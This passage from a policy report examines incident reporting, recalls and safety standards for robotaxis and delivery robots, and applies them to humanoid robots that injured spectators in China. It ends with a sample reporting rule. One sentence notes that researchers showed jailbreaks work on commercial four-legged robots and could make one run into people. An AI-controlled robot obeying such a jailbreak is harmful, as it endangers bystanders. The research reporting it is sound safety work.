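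The rounding error tripped a diagnostic check meant to detect errors in the car's calculated position, and the ADS shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated every affected vehicle the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022).

NHTSA asked for a recall almost four months later, on February 24, 2022. The recall covered three vehicles and was the first for an ADS. It came too late to speed up the repair, but it established that driving software can have a safety defect like any other vehicle part.

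California suspended the company's driverless testing permit that December, according to Claims Journal. (The California State Assembly paper says the DMV revoked it, but also that the DMV gave the company a permit again by late 2022, on condition that it used safety drivers.)

Pony.ai's engineers could test their fix by feeding the same numbers back into the program and checking whether it still shut down. Waymo's fix was harder to test because its engineers had to correct how the software predicts what other drivers intend to do. The new predictions have to hold for every bus, street layout and line of traffic the cars will meet, sometimes with a remote worker involved. Replaying the Atlanta incident would show whether the car now waits there, but not whether it will wait everywhere.

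Both companies nonetheless filed the same kind of report, describing the defect and the remedy. When the fault lies in a car's driving decisions, NHTSA could also require the company to say which behavior it will track after the fix, over how many encounters, and what result would mean the fix had failed.

### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous vehicles, comes close to this idea. Koopman led its first draft. A company that follows the standard builds a safety case and attaches measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in it. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim may be false.

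A company might claim that its cars stay stopped for school buses in all but one of every 100,000 encounters. It would count every wrong pass, including those that hurt nobody, so this indicator could reveal a problem long before any crash report. A run of wrong passes would invalidate the claim, and the company would have to change the software, restrict the cars or revise its safety argument.

UL 4600 leaves the thresholds for safety indicators to the company, which could choose easy ones. The standard also doesn't require the company to publish its indicators or tell competitors when one fails, so the rest of the industry could learn nothing even from a company that follows the standard carefully.

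| Standard | Latest edition | What it covers | Use of incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | The company tracks indicators and updates its safety case when they fail |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Level 3 and 4 road vehicles | The developer keeps monitoring the system after release |
| ISO 4448 | Part 1, 2024 | Robots in public areas, including sidewalks | Part 1 is an overview and sets no requirements |
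| UL 3300 | First, 2024 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | Mainly tests of the product before sale |
| ISO 13482 | 2014, under revision | Personal care robots, such as mobile servants and person carriers | Mainly a risk assessment by the designer |

ISO/TS 5083 gives developers guidance on designing and testing an ADS and on gathering evidence that it is safe. It is a technical specification, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO reviews technical specifications after three years, and evidence from the field could be added to the text then, although companies are not obliged to provide any.

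The most relevant series for sidewalk robots is ISO 4448, which covers how robots should behave around pedestrians and at curbs. Part 1 is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements. A city therefore can't usefully make conformity with the series a permit condition until the more specific parts are finished.

UL 3300 and ISO 13482 deal with the machine itself. A laboratory can use them to check for hazards such as electric shock, fire, instability or a failure to stop. They are of little help when a robot without such faults behaves badly, like the Serve robot that stopped in front of a mobility scooter.

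No US regulator appears to require a robotaxi or delivery-robot company to meet any of the five standards. California asks robotaxi companies to name the standards they applied but lets them choose. In the European Union, ISO 13482 has some legal weight because regulators presume that a personal care robot built to it meets the matching requirements of EU machinery law. A manufacturer can also prove that its robot is safe another way. The UN regulations on automated driving, which include in-service monitoring, will put a stronger duty on manufacturers than any of these standards.

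### Has an incident ever changed a standard?

It is hard to find a documented case in which a reported ADS incident changed a published standard or a federal vehicle rule. Some influence probably goes unrecorded, because standards committees seldom explain in public why they changed a clause. In 2020, for example, SAE International revised its guidance on testing with safety drivers, about a year after the NTSB published its findings on the Uber crash in Tempe. The crash may well have prompted some of the changes, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

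State rules are a much clearer example. The California State Assembly paper traces the 2024 law on emergency phone lines, geofencing and police notices to the concerns of San Francisco's public safety officials. It also notes that the DMV's new power to restrict a fleet mirrors the 50 percent cut that Cruise accepted voluntarily in August 2023. The DMV's rules took effect in April 2026, 32 months after the August 2023 incidents.

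Federal rulemaking for driverless vehicles has mostly started from vehicle design. In 2022 NHTSA adapted its occupant-protection standards to vehicles without a steering wheel or a conventional driver's seat. In September 2025 it announced plans to amend its standards on gear selectors, windshield wiping and defrosting, and lights. These changes deal with questions such as whether a car with no driver needs wipers. They make it easier to sell unusual vehicles but don't affect how a vehicle behaves near a school bus.

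The law makes behavior difficult to regulate this way. A federal vehicle standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms, so NHTSA needs a test that gives the same result each time. Such a test is easy to write for stopping within a set distance from 30 mph, but not for understanding when to stay stopped for a school bus.

Koopman proposes federal tests of how self-driving cars handle school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railroad crossings. He accepts that a road test can't prove a car safe, but thinks it would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road. It would also give NHTSA a firmer basis for recalls. At present the agency has to show that a behavior amounts to a safety defect. If a standard covered the behavior, NHTSA would only have to show that the car violated it, without arguing about how dangerous the failure was.

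The events in Austin suggest that such a test might catch little. Waymo collected data from its cars during four hours with seven real buses, but the violations continued. The cars also usually stopped for buses at first, so they would probably have passed a simple test of stopping. A useful test would have to keep the bus there for a while, add traffic behind the car, and include what remote workers do. It would be worth having as a minimum, as long as officials didn't treat a pass as proof of safety.

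NHTSA could draw on NTSB recommendations to write such a rule. The NTSB intends to issue recommendations from its investigation of the Austin incidents, which Koopman estimates will probably take 12 to 24 months. But NHTSA has often been slow to act on the board's recommendations. Koopman lists six, the oldest from 2015, for which the board rated the response of NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable.

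### Does a fleet that updates overnight need standards?

Supporters of fast software updates have a good case that shared standards matter less than they used to. Regulators wrote standards for cars partly because cars were hard to repair after sale. Owners ignored recall letters, so a dangerous part could stay on the road for years. A robotaxi company owns its cars and can correct all of them at once. Waymo took 12 days to correct its fleet, and Pony.ai took one. A standard that takes five years to write might describe software that no company still uses, and might stop companies from adopting something better.

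Fleets also ought to learn better than people do. A ticket for passing a school bus teaches only one human driver, while Waymo could in principle correct thousands of cars after a single ticket. But Pickford, an Austin school official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people rarely reoffend, while "the Waymos were not learning". According to Koopman, about 2 percent of the drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffend.

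The school-bus fault first appeared in a fleet-wide update in August 2025, although Waymo already had the feature for getting out of the way of buses. Waymo can repair every car in 12 days, but an update can also spread a fault about as quickly, and the fleet's earlier safe miles were driven with different software. This makes some outside check more important, such as a fixed set of situations that every new release must handle before it goes to the whole fleet.

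Updates also don't help other companies. As Koopman points out, without a public investigation Waymo would keep the lessons to itself. Zoox, Tesla or a future competitor would then have to discover the school-bus problem with its own cars, putting more children at risk.

Other companies could use a description of the situation, in which a car stops for a school bus, waits, and then something prompts it to move before the stop arm goes in. Waymo's code correction would be useless to a company whose software is built differently, and a competitor whose cars have no feature for making way for buses can't have this exact bug. But that competitor could still test its own software on hundreds of simulated versions of the situation without seeing Waymo's code. It could also check what its remote workers see when a car sends them a question about a bus.

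Two paragraphs of Waymo's public recall report contain enough detail to write the basic test scenario. The report doesn't cover the January incident, which happened a month after Waymo filed it, and the public knows about the question sent to Michigan only because the NTSB chose to investigate. NHTSA could close much of this gap without writing a vehicle standard. When a remedy depends on a car's driving decisions, the agency could publish a scenario that other companies can test, along with the number of encounters and failures since the fix. Those figures would reveal little about how Waymo's software works, and school districts could also use them to decide what to ask of the next robotaxi company.

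## What can oversight of humanoids and other AI-controlled robots take from these programs?

Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine's body. Driverless cars and delivery robots are the most familiar kinds on streets, but companies are also putting humanoid robots, four-legged robots and wheeled security robots into malls, museums and parks. No government appears to run a system for these robots like the crash reports and permits that cover driverless cars. The duties to report incidents and keep logs would transfer fairly easily. Test-mile permits and comparisons with human drivers would be much harder to copy, because a robot that dances in a mall covers no distance and there is no human record to compare it with.

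### Kicks, falls and an unwanted hug

In *Embodied AI*, a review of policy in the US, the UK and the EU, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) call the term "embodied AI" partly a marketing technique that sets recent products apart from ordinary robots. But the software has changed. Older robots mostly repeated one task in one place, while newer ones can run general models that turn a camera image and a plain-language instruction into movement.

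China makes the most humanoids. More than 140 Chinese manufacturers released over 330 models in 2025, according to Xinhua Silk Road (2026). *China proposes new rules to regulate humanoid robot emotional bonds* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reports that the country expects to build more than 100,000 machines in 2026. Some are for guarding and policing, and the OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026) describes riot-control models that companies showed in Beijing.

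Most of the known injuries happened at performances. In a case that became public in August 2026, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree was performing martial arts at a science museum in Xiangyang when it kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth. Her family settled with the museum's operator, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026).

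On June 1, a humanoid had kicked a boy at an amusement park in Urumqi while performing similar moves near children, with no clear barrier between them. According to the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI, the robot was probably Unitree's G1 and nobody had established the cause. The boy's mother said he wasn't seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), which appears to describe the same kick, reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended".

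In March, a dancing robot in a Shaanxi mall hit a child in the face with its arm. It hadn't detected the child and kept dancing, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). At a mall in Chengdu on February 3, an elderly spectator collided with a robot while trying to get out of its way and went to the hospital. The manufacturer's name didn't become public, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding*.

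Documented injuries from security robots and four-legged robots are harder to find. The best-known case dates from 2016, when a Knightscope security robot knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a shopping center in Palo Alto, California. For four-legged robots, Perlo and colleagues are more worried about deliberate misuse. Researchers have shown that jailbreaks, inputs that get past a language model's safeguards, also work on commercial four-legged robots, so an attacker could make one run into people.

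China had no reporting rule specifically for humanoids when these performances went wrong. General safety law may have required a report in some cases, but no authority appears to have published a finding on any of the incidents. The girl's family could settle with the museum, but the spectator in Chengdu may not have known whose robot it was.

Most of what the public knows therefore comes from registers that collect press reports. The OECD's monitor uses software to gather and label news stories, which is quick but produces mistakes. In its entry on police humanoids, the explanation for the label describes an unrelated event, in which a shop robot reacted aggressively to a push. The Machine Record covers only commercial robots and is more careful. It links each claim to a source, saves copies of the pages, and publishes companies' replies unedited. It also sells alerts and company dossiers.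 Even so, its item *NHTSA opened a recall query* is based on three news stories and no NHTSA document. A private register can't require anyone to hand over a log, and it will usually miss an incident that nobody filmed.

### What existing law requires

Several general laws already cover some robots in public places:

| Law | Whom or what it covers | What must be reported | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
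| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Products for consumers | Signs of a defect that could seriously hurt people | 24 hours | In force |
| US workplace safety rules | Employees | Death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 for the rest | In force |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Products for consumers | Accidents that cause death or serious harm to health | Without undue delay | In force since December 2024 |
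| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days at most, 10 for a death | Effectively from December 2027; robots to follow through machinery law by August 2028 |
| China's draft humanoid standards | Humanoids | No incident reports announced | None | Open for comment until December 9, 2026 |

In the United States, a humanoid sold as a household helper would probably count as a consumer product. A security robot that a mall leases probably wouldn't, because consumers neither buy it nor use it. The duty to report also depends on a defect, so a maker may decide it has nothing to report if it believes that its robot worked as programmed and that a child was standing too close.

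The workplace rules protect staff, so they don't cover a shopper's broken arm. They also leave out most minor injuries. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a December 2025 test in which a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements. In an American workplace, the employer would have had to notify the government only if the engineer had been admitted to a hospital.

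The EU's AI Act was going to require incident reports for AI in machinery from August 2027. In July 2026 the EU dropped this requirement because manufacturers would have had to satisfy two overlapping laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery, which includes robots, onto a list of products to which only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply. Article 73, which requires the incident reports, isn't one of them.

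According to the legal guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including one that reflects Article 73, and these requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, warns that the result depends on exactly what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, so for about 18 months a robot maker will have to meet its safety requirements before a sale but will have no AI-specific duty to report what happens afterward.

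A robot's use can bring it under the AI Act sooner. Some policing and face-recognition systems count as high-risk regardless of the machine they run on, and the rules for those uses apply from December 2, 2027, according to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026). Those rules could cover a security robot that identifies faces in a crowd. A robot that only replays a fixed dance might not be covered by either set of rules, since they cover AI that affects safety.

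China is moving faster, but mostly toward identifying robots and recording what they do. In February 2026 the industry ministry published a six-part system of standards for humanoids, with one part on safety and ethics, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). In May it introduced an identity code for each machine. On November 30 the science ministry told developers to include ways for a person to suspend or stop a robot, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

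Two days later the industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) lists data recording, mechanical safety and the management of the whole machine among their subjects. The ethics standard would require a tamper-proof identifier so that officials could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. But officials can trace an incident only if they hear about it, and none of the nine standards is specifically about reporting injuries, though the one on managing the whole machine could cover it.

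### What researchers propose

Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to certify robots before the public encounters them, with stricter tests for riskier uses. Each robot would come with a document stating how its developer trained it and where it is meant to work. It might also broadcast its identity, as drones must in the United States, and it would carry a "black box" that keeps the sensor data from the minutes before an accident. They suggest adapting Britain's "authorised self-driving entity" so that one organization is clearly responsible. They don't say which regulator would certify robots, and they doubt that existing consumer-safety laboratories could.

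Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, argues that governments will fall behind because they can't see where companies are using robots. Liu proposes that companies with large deployments regularly report the model version, the provider, the site and the operating hours. Most of Liu's paper is about jobs, but the same data would supply the exposure figures needed to turn accident counts into rates. Liu also wants the companies that supply the software and assemble the system to have a duty to notify authorities of incidents, which would help when the company using the robot can't explain what it did.

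*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of technical research, predicts that shared incident reporting, outside certification and transparent logs will emerge, but does not say who would create them. Neither Perlo and colleagues nor Liu specifies what event would trigger a report or how soon it would be due. The vehicle programs have years of experience with those choices.

### Which features would transfer

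A witness to a robotaxi crash can read the license plate, and the permit names the company responsible. A humanoid at a public event may involve a manufacturer, a software developer, a rental firm and a venue, and none of their names has to be on the robot. China's code for humanoids partly solves this problem. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*, the code has 29 characters: two for the country, four for the company, six for the model, and 17 more. An investigator could use it to identify the manufacturer, but not necessarily whoever was operating the robot at the time, and a bystander is unlikely to remember it. A short painted number, like the ones on delivery robots, would help a witness more than the code if the city kept a list of operators.

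Reporting every contact is harder with humanoids than with cars. A car should never touch a pedestrian, so any contact means something went wrong, but people shake hands with humanoids and pose for pictures with an arm around them. If a rule covered every touch, the operator would file hundreds of reports a day. If it covered only malfunctions, the operator could say the robot was working as intended, as the engineers did about the kick. A better test is whether the person had agreed to that kind of contact, which they can answer without knowing anything about the software.

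A driverless car can usually make itself safer by stopping, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance to stay upright and may topple onto someone nearby if it loses power. Falls near people should therefore be reportable even when nobody is hurt. According to Perlo and colleagues, the International Organization for Standardization announced plans for a humanoid standard in May 2025. That standard could define how a humanoid should stop safely.

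California's reports on stuck robotaxis depend on traffic lanes, which a pedestrian shopping street doesn't have. A robot standing still is unlikely to bother anyone on a wide plaza but is dangerous in front of a fire exit. A rule could list the places where blockages matter, such as doors, ramps and narrow walkways, and require a report of any blockage there that lasts more than a few minutes. A time limit would also avoid the weakness in California's definition of a stuck vehicle.

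Exposure for a performing robot is more naturally measured in hours spent in public within reach of people than in miles. There is no human benchmark, because nobody records how often street dancers hit spectators. Regulators would therefore have to compare robots with one another, or one software version with the next.

Even that would take a lot of data. By the 3/*n* rule, operators would need 30,000 hours in public without an injury to show that injuries happen less than once in 10,000 hours. Ten robots that each perform for two hours a day would take about four years to log that many. Cities would have to pool their figures, and until they did, they would learn more from each incident than from any rate.

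Staged permits work for cars because the state controls the roads and can bar untested vehicles from them. The owner of a mall or museum, however, can bring in a robot without a state permit. A city could still require permits for robots on its own streets and in its parks. The first stage could keep the robot behind a barrier, the second could let it walk among people with an attendant who can stop it, and a later stage could let it work alone. For private buildings open to the public, the most practical equivalent might be a safety standard that insurers or fire inspectors require.

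Graded restrictions look promising even without a permit system. California could take Waymo off freeways because its cars failed there. The humanoid failures in Urumqi and Xiangyang both involved martial arts within reach of children, so an authority could require a barrier for kicks without restricting slower routines. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a limit on robotaxis, because a robotaxi company can change its whole fleet from its own offices, whereas a humanoid's buyer may program its movements. The restriction should therefore apply to whoever runs the performance.

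Preserved logs may be the easiest feature to copy, and the Cruise case showed how important they can be. In 2025 Perlo and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act called for keeping such records for at least six months, while the EU's Machinery Regulation called for a year. The 2026 change gives the Commission a chance to set a single period. A humanoid's log must also record whether the robot was running a fixed routine, acting autonomously or being operated by a person with a controller, since each case needs a different remedy.

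An independent investigator would need the most new law, because the NTSB and Britain's future inspectors deal only with transport. Yet the humanoid cases are similar enough that one engineer could learn a lot from a few of them. In Shaanxi the robot continued its routine after hitting a child, and in Urumqi and Xiangyang robots kicked children during displays. An investigator with the logs could find out whether these routines use the robot's sensors to look for people at all. If they don't, every venue that hires such a robot needs to know.

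### A sample rule for a shopping street

The rule below is for a humanoid that works or performs on a shopping street. It combines Auburn's 24-hour deadline and San Francisco's monthly list with reporting triggers for the ways humanoids go wrong.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who reports | The business that puts the robot in the street. The manufacturer must help it read the logs. |
| Urgent trigger | Someone is injured, or says so, by the robot or while avoiding or reacting to it; or the robot strikes anyone on the head. |
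| Routine trigger | The robot touches a person in a way they hadn't agreed to, falls within two meters of a member of the public, or blocks a door, ramp or walkway for more than five minutes. |
| Deadline | Urgent: 24 hours after the event, or after the first complaint if nobody noticed at the time. Routine: the 15th of the next month. |
| Contents | Time, place, robot's number, model and software version; whether a fixed routine, the robot's own software or a person was in control; what happened; any barrier; any sign of tampering. An urgent report includes video and logs from a minute before the event until staff remove the robot. The monthly report gives the hours the robot spent in public. |
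| Recipient | The city office that licenses the street, which forwards urgent reports to the national product-safety agency and publishes monthly totals. |

If the Xiangyang kick had happened in this street, the operator would have had 24 hours to report it, because the robot struck the girl's head and injured her. The operator would have had to report it even if it settled with her family. Within a day, the city would have known which routine the robot was running and whether there was a barrier, which is enough information to stop kicks near spectators the same week. The Urumqi kick became public almost three months before the Xiangyang case, so forwarding a report of it might also have warned other venues in time.

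The second incident is milder. During a performance at Xi'an Eurasia University in April 2026, a humanoid pulled a student into a hug, and staff had to pull it away. She wasn't injured, according to Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (2026). Even if she had agreed to dance beside the robot, she hadn't agreed to be hugged, so the event would go into the monthly report. A rule based on injury would miss it. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes the hug to interference from drone signals. If the logs confirmed this, other robots that use the same kind of radio link could have the same problem, and a smaller person might be hurt.

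The third involved no contact, and the accounts give few details. A woman went to the hospital after a humanoid startled her, according to Humanoid Intel's *What Happens When Humanoids Meet Unsuspecting Public?*, which relays a CBS News story without identifying the robot or her injury. *Robot Injury Watch*, another aggregator, describes what is probably the same event, places it in Macau and gives her age as 70. The sample rule would treat it as urgent because she was hurt while reacting to the robot. The federal order for cars wouldn't cover a similar scare. The robot may have done nothing wrong, and filing a report wouldn't mean it had. The report would establish which robot it was, how close it came and what it was doing, none of which seems to be publicly known.

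The rule should also exclude some incidents. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes an XPeng humanoid that fell on a stage in Shenzhen early in 2026. If no member of the public was within two meters, the company would have to report only its operating hours to the city.

### Small firms, bystanders and bad timing

Many humanoid operators are small. A rental firm with two robots has no compliance department, and a venue may hire a robot for one afternoon. Liu suggests scaling the cost of compliance to the size and risk of the deployment, which makes sense for routine paperwork. A firm with a few robots could report its operating hours once a quarter. But every operator should have to report injuries, because a single robot can knock out a child's teeth and a report should take only a couple of hours.

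Privacy is a stronger objection. Logs that protect an injured person also record everyone else in the street. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* that two proposed class actions filed in Chicago on October 9, 2026, accuse Coco and Serve of scanning customers' faces and hands without the written consent that Illinois law requires. The plaintiffs also allege that the robots scan people they pass on the sidewalk, that Coco shared data with OpenAI for AI training, and that Serve licensed video to other companies.

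Both companies deny the claims. Coco says it has collected no biometric data in Chicago, and Serve says it doesn't use its data to identify people. The plaintiffs want $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. If a court accepted the claim about passers-by and counted one negligent violation for each of 100,000 people, damages would total $100 million.

A company facing that risk has good reason to delete footage quickly, but investigators need it kept. The law can serve both aims if it specifies what to keep. The robot could overwrite its recordings within an hour or so unless a reportable event happens, and then save only the few minutes around it. A robot needs to detect people to avoid hitting them, but it doesn't need to identify them. The Illinois law covers scans of face and hand geometry, so video that nobody analyzes for faces should be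 safer legally. Lidar is a harder case because it measures shapes by design. Perlo and colleagues note that black boxes give hackers something new to steal, so the operator would have to encrypt the saved files and delete them once the case is closed.

The last objection is that it's too early for rules. Humanoids are changing quickly, and most of the public ones are entertainers, so a rule written for dancing robots may fit badly when humanoids start carrying shopping or guarding doors. California's disengagement counts showed that a poor measure can last a long time. Perlo and colleagues also consider whether competition between companies on safety might be enough. But customers can't punish an unsafe manufacturer if its name never comes out, as in Chengdu.

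Liu cites an old dilemma, that a new technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects and hardest to shape once they are plain. Incident reporting suits that situation better than a design rule would, because it produces the evidence that later rules will need without telling engineers how to build the robot. A city could write the sample rule to expire after two years unless the council renews it, and publish the reports beforehand so that the council can see which triggers led to useful reports.
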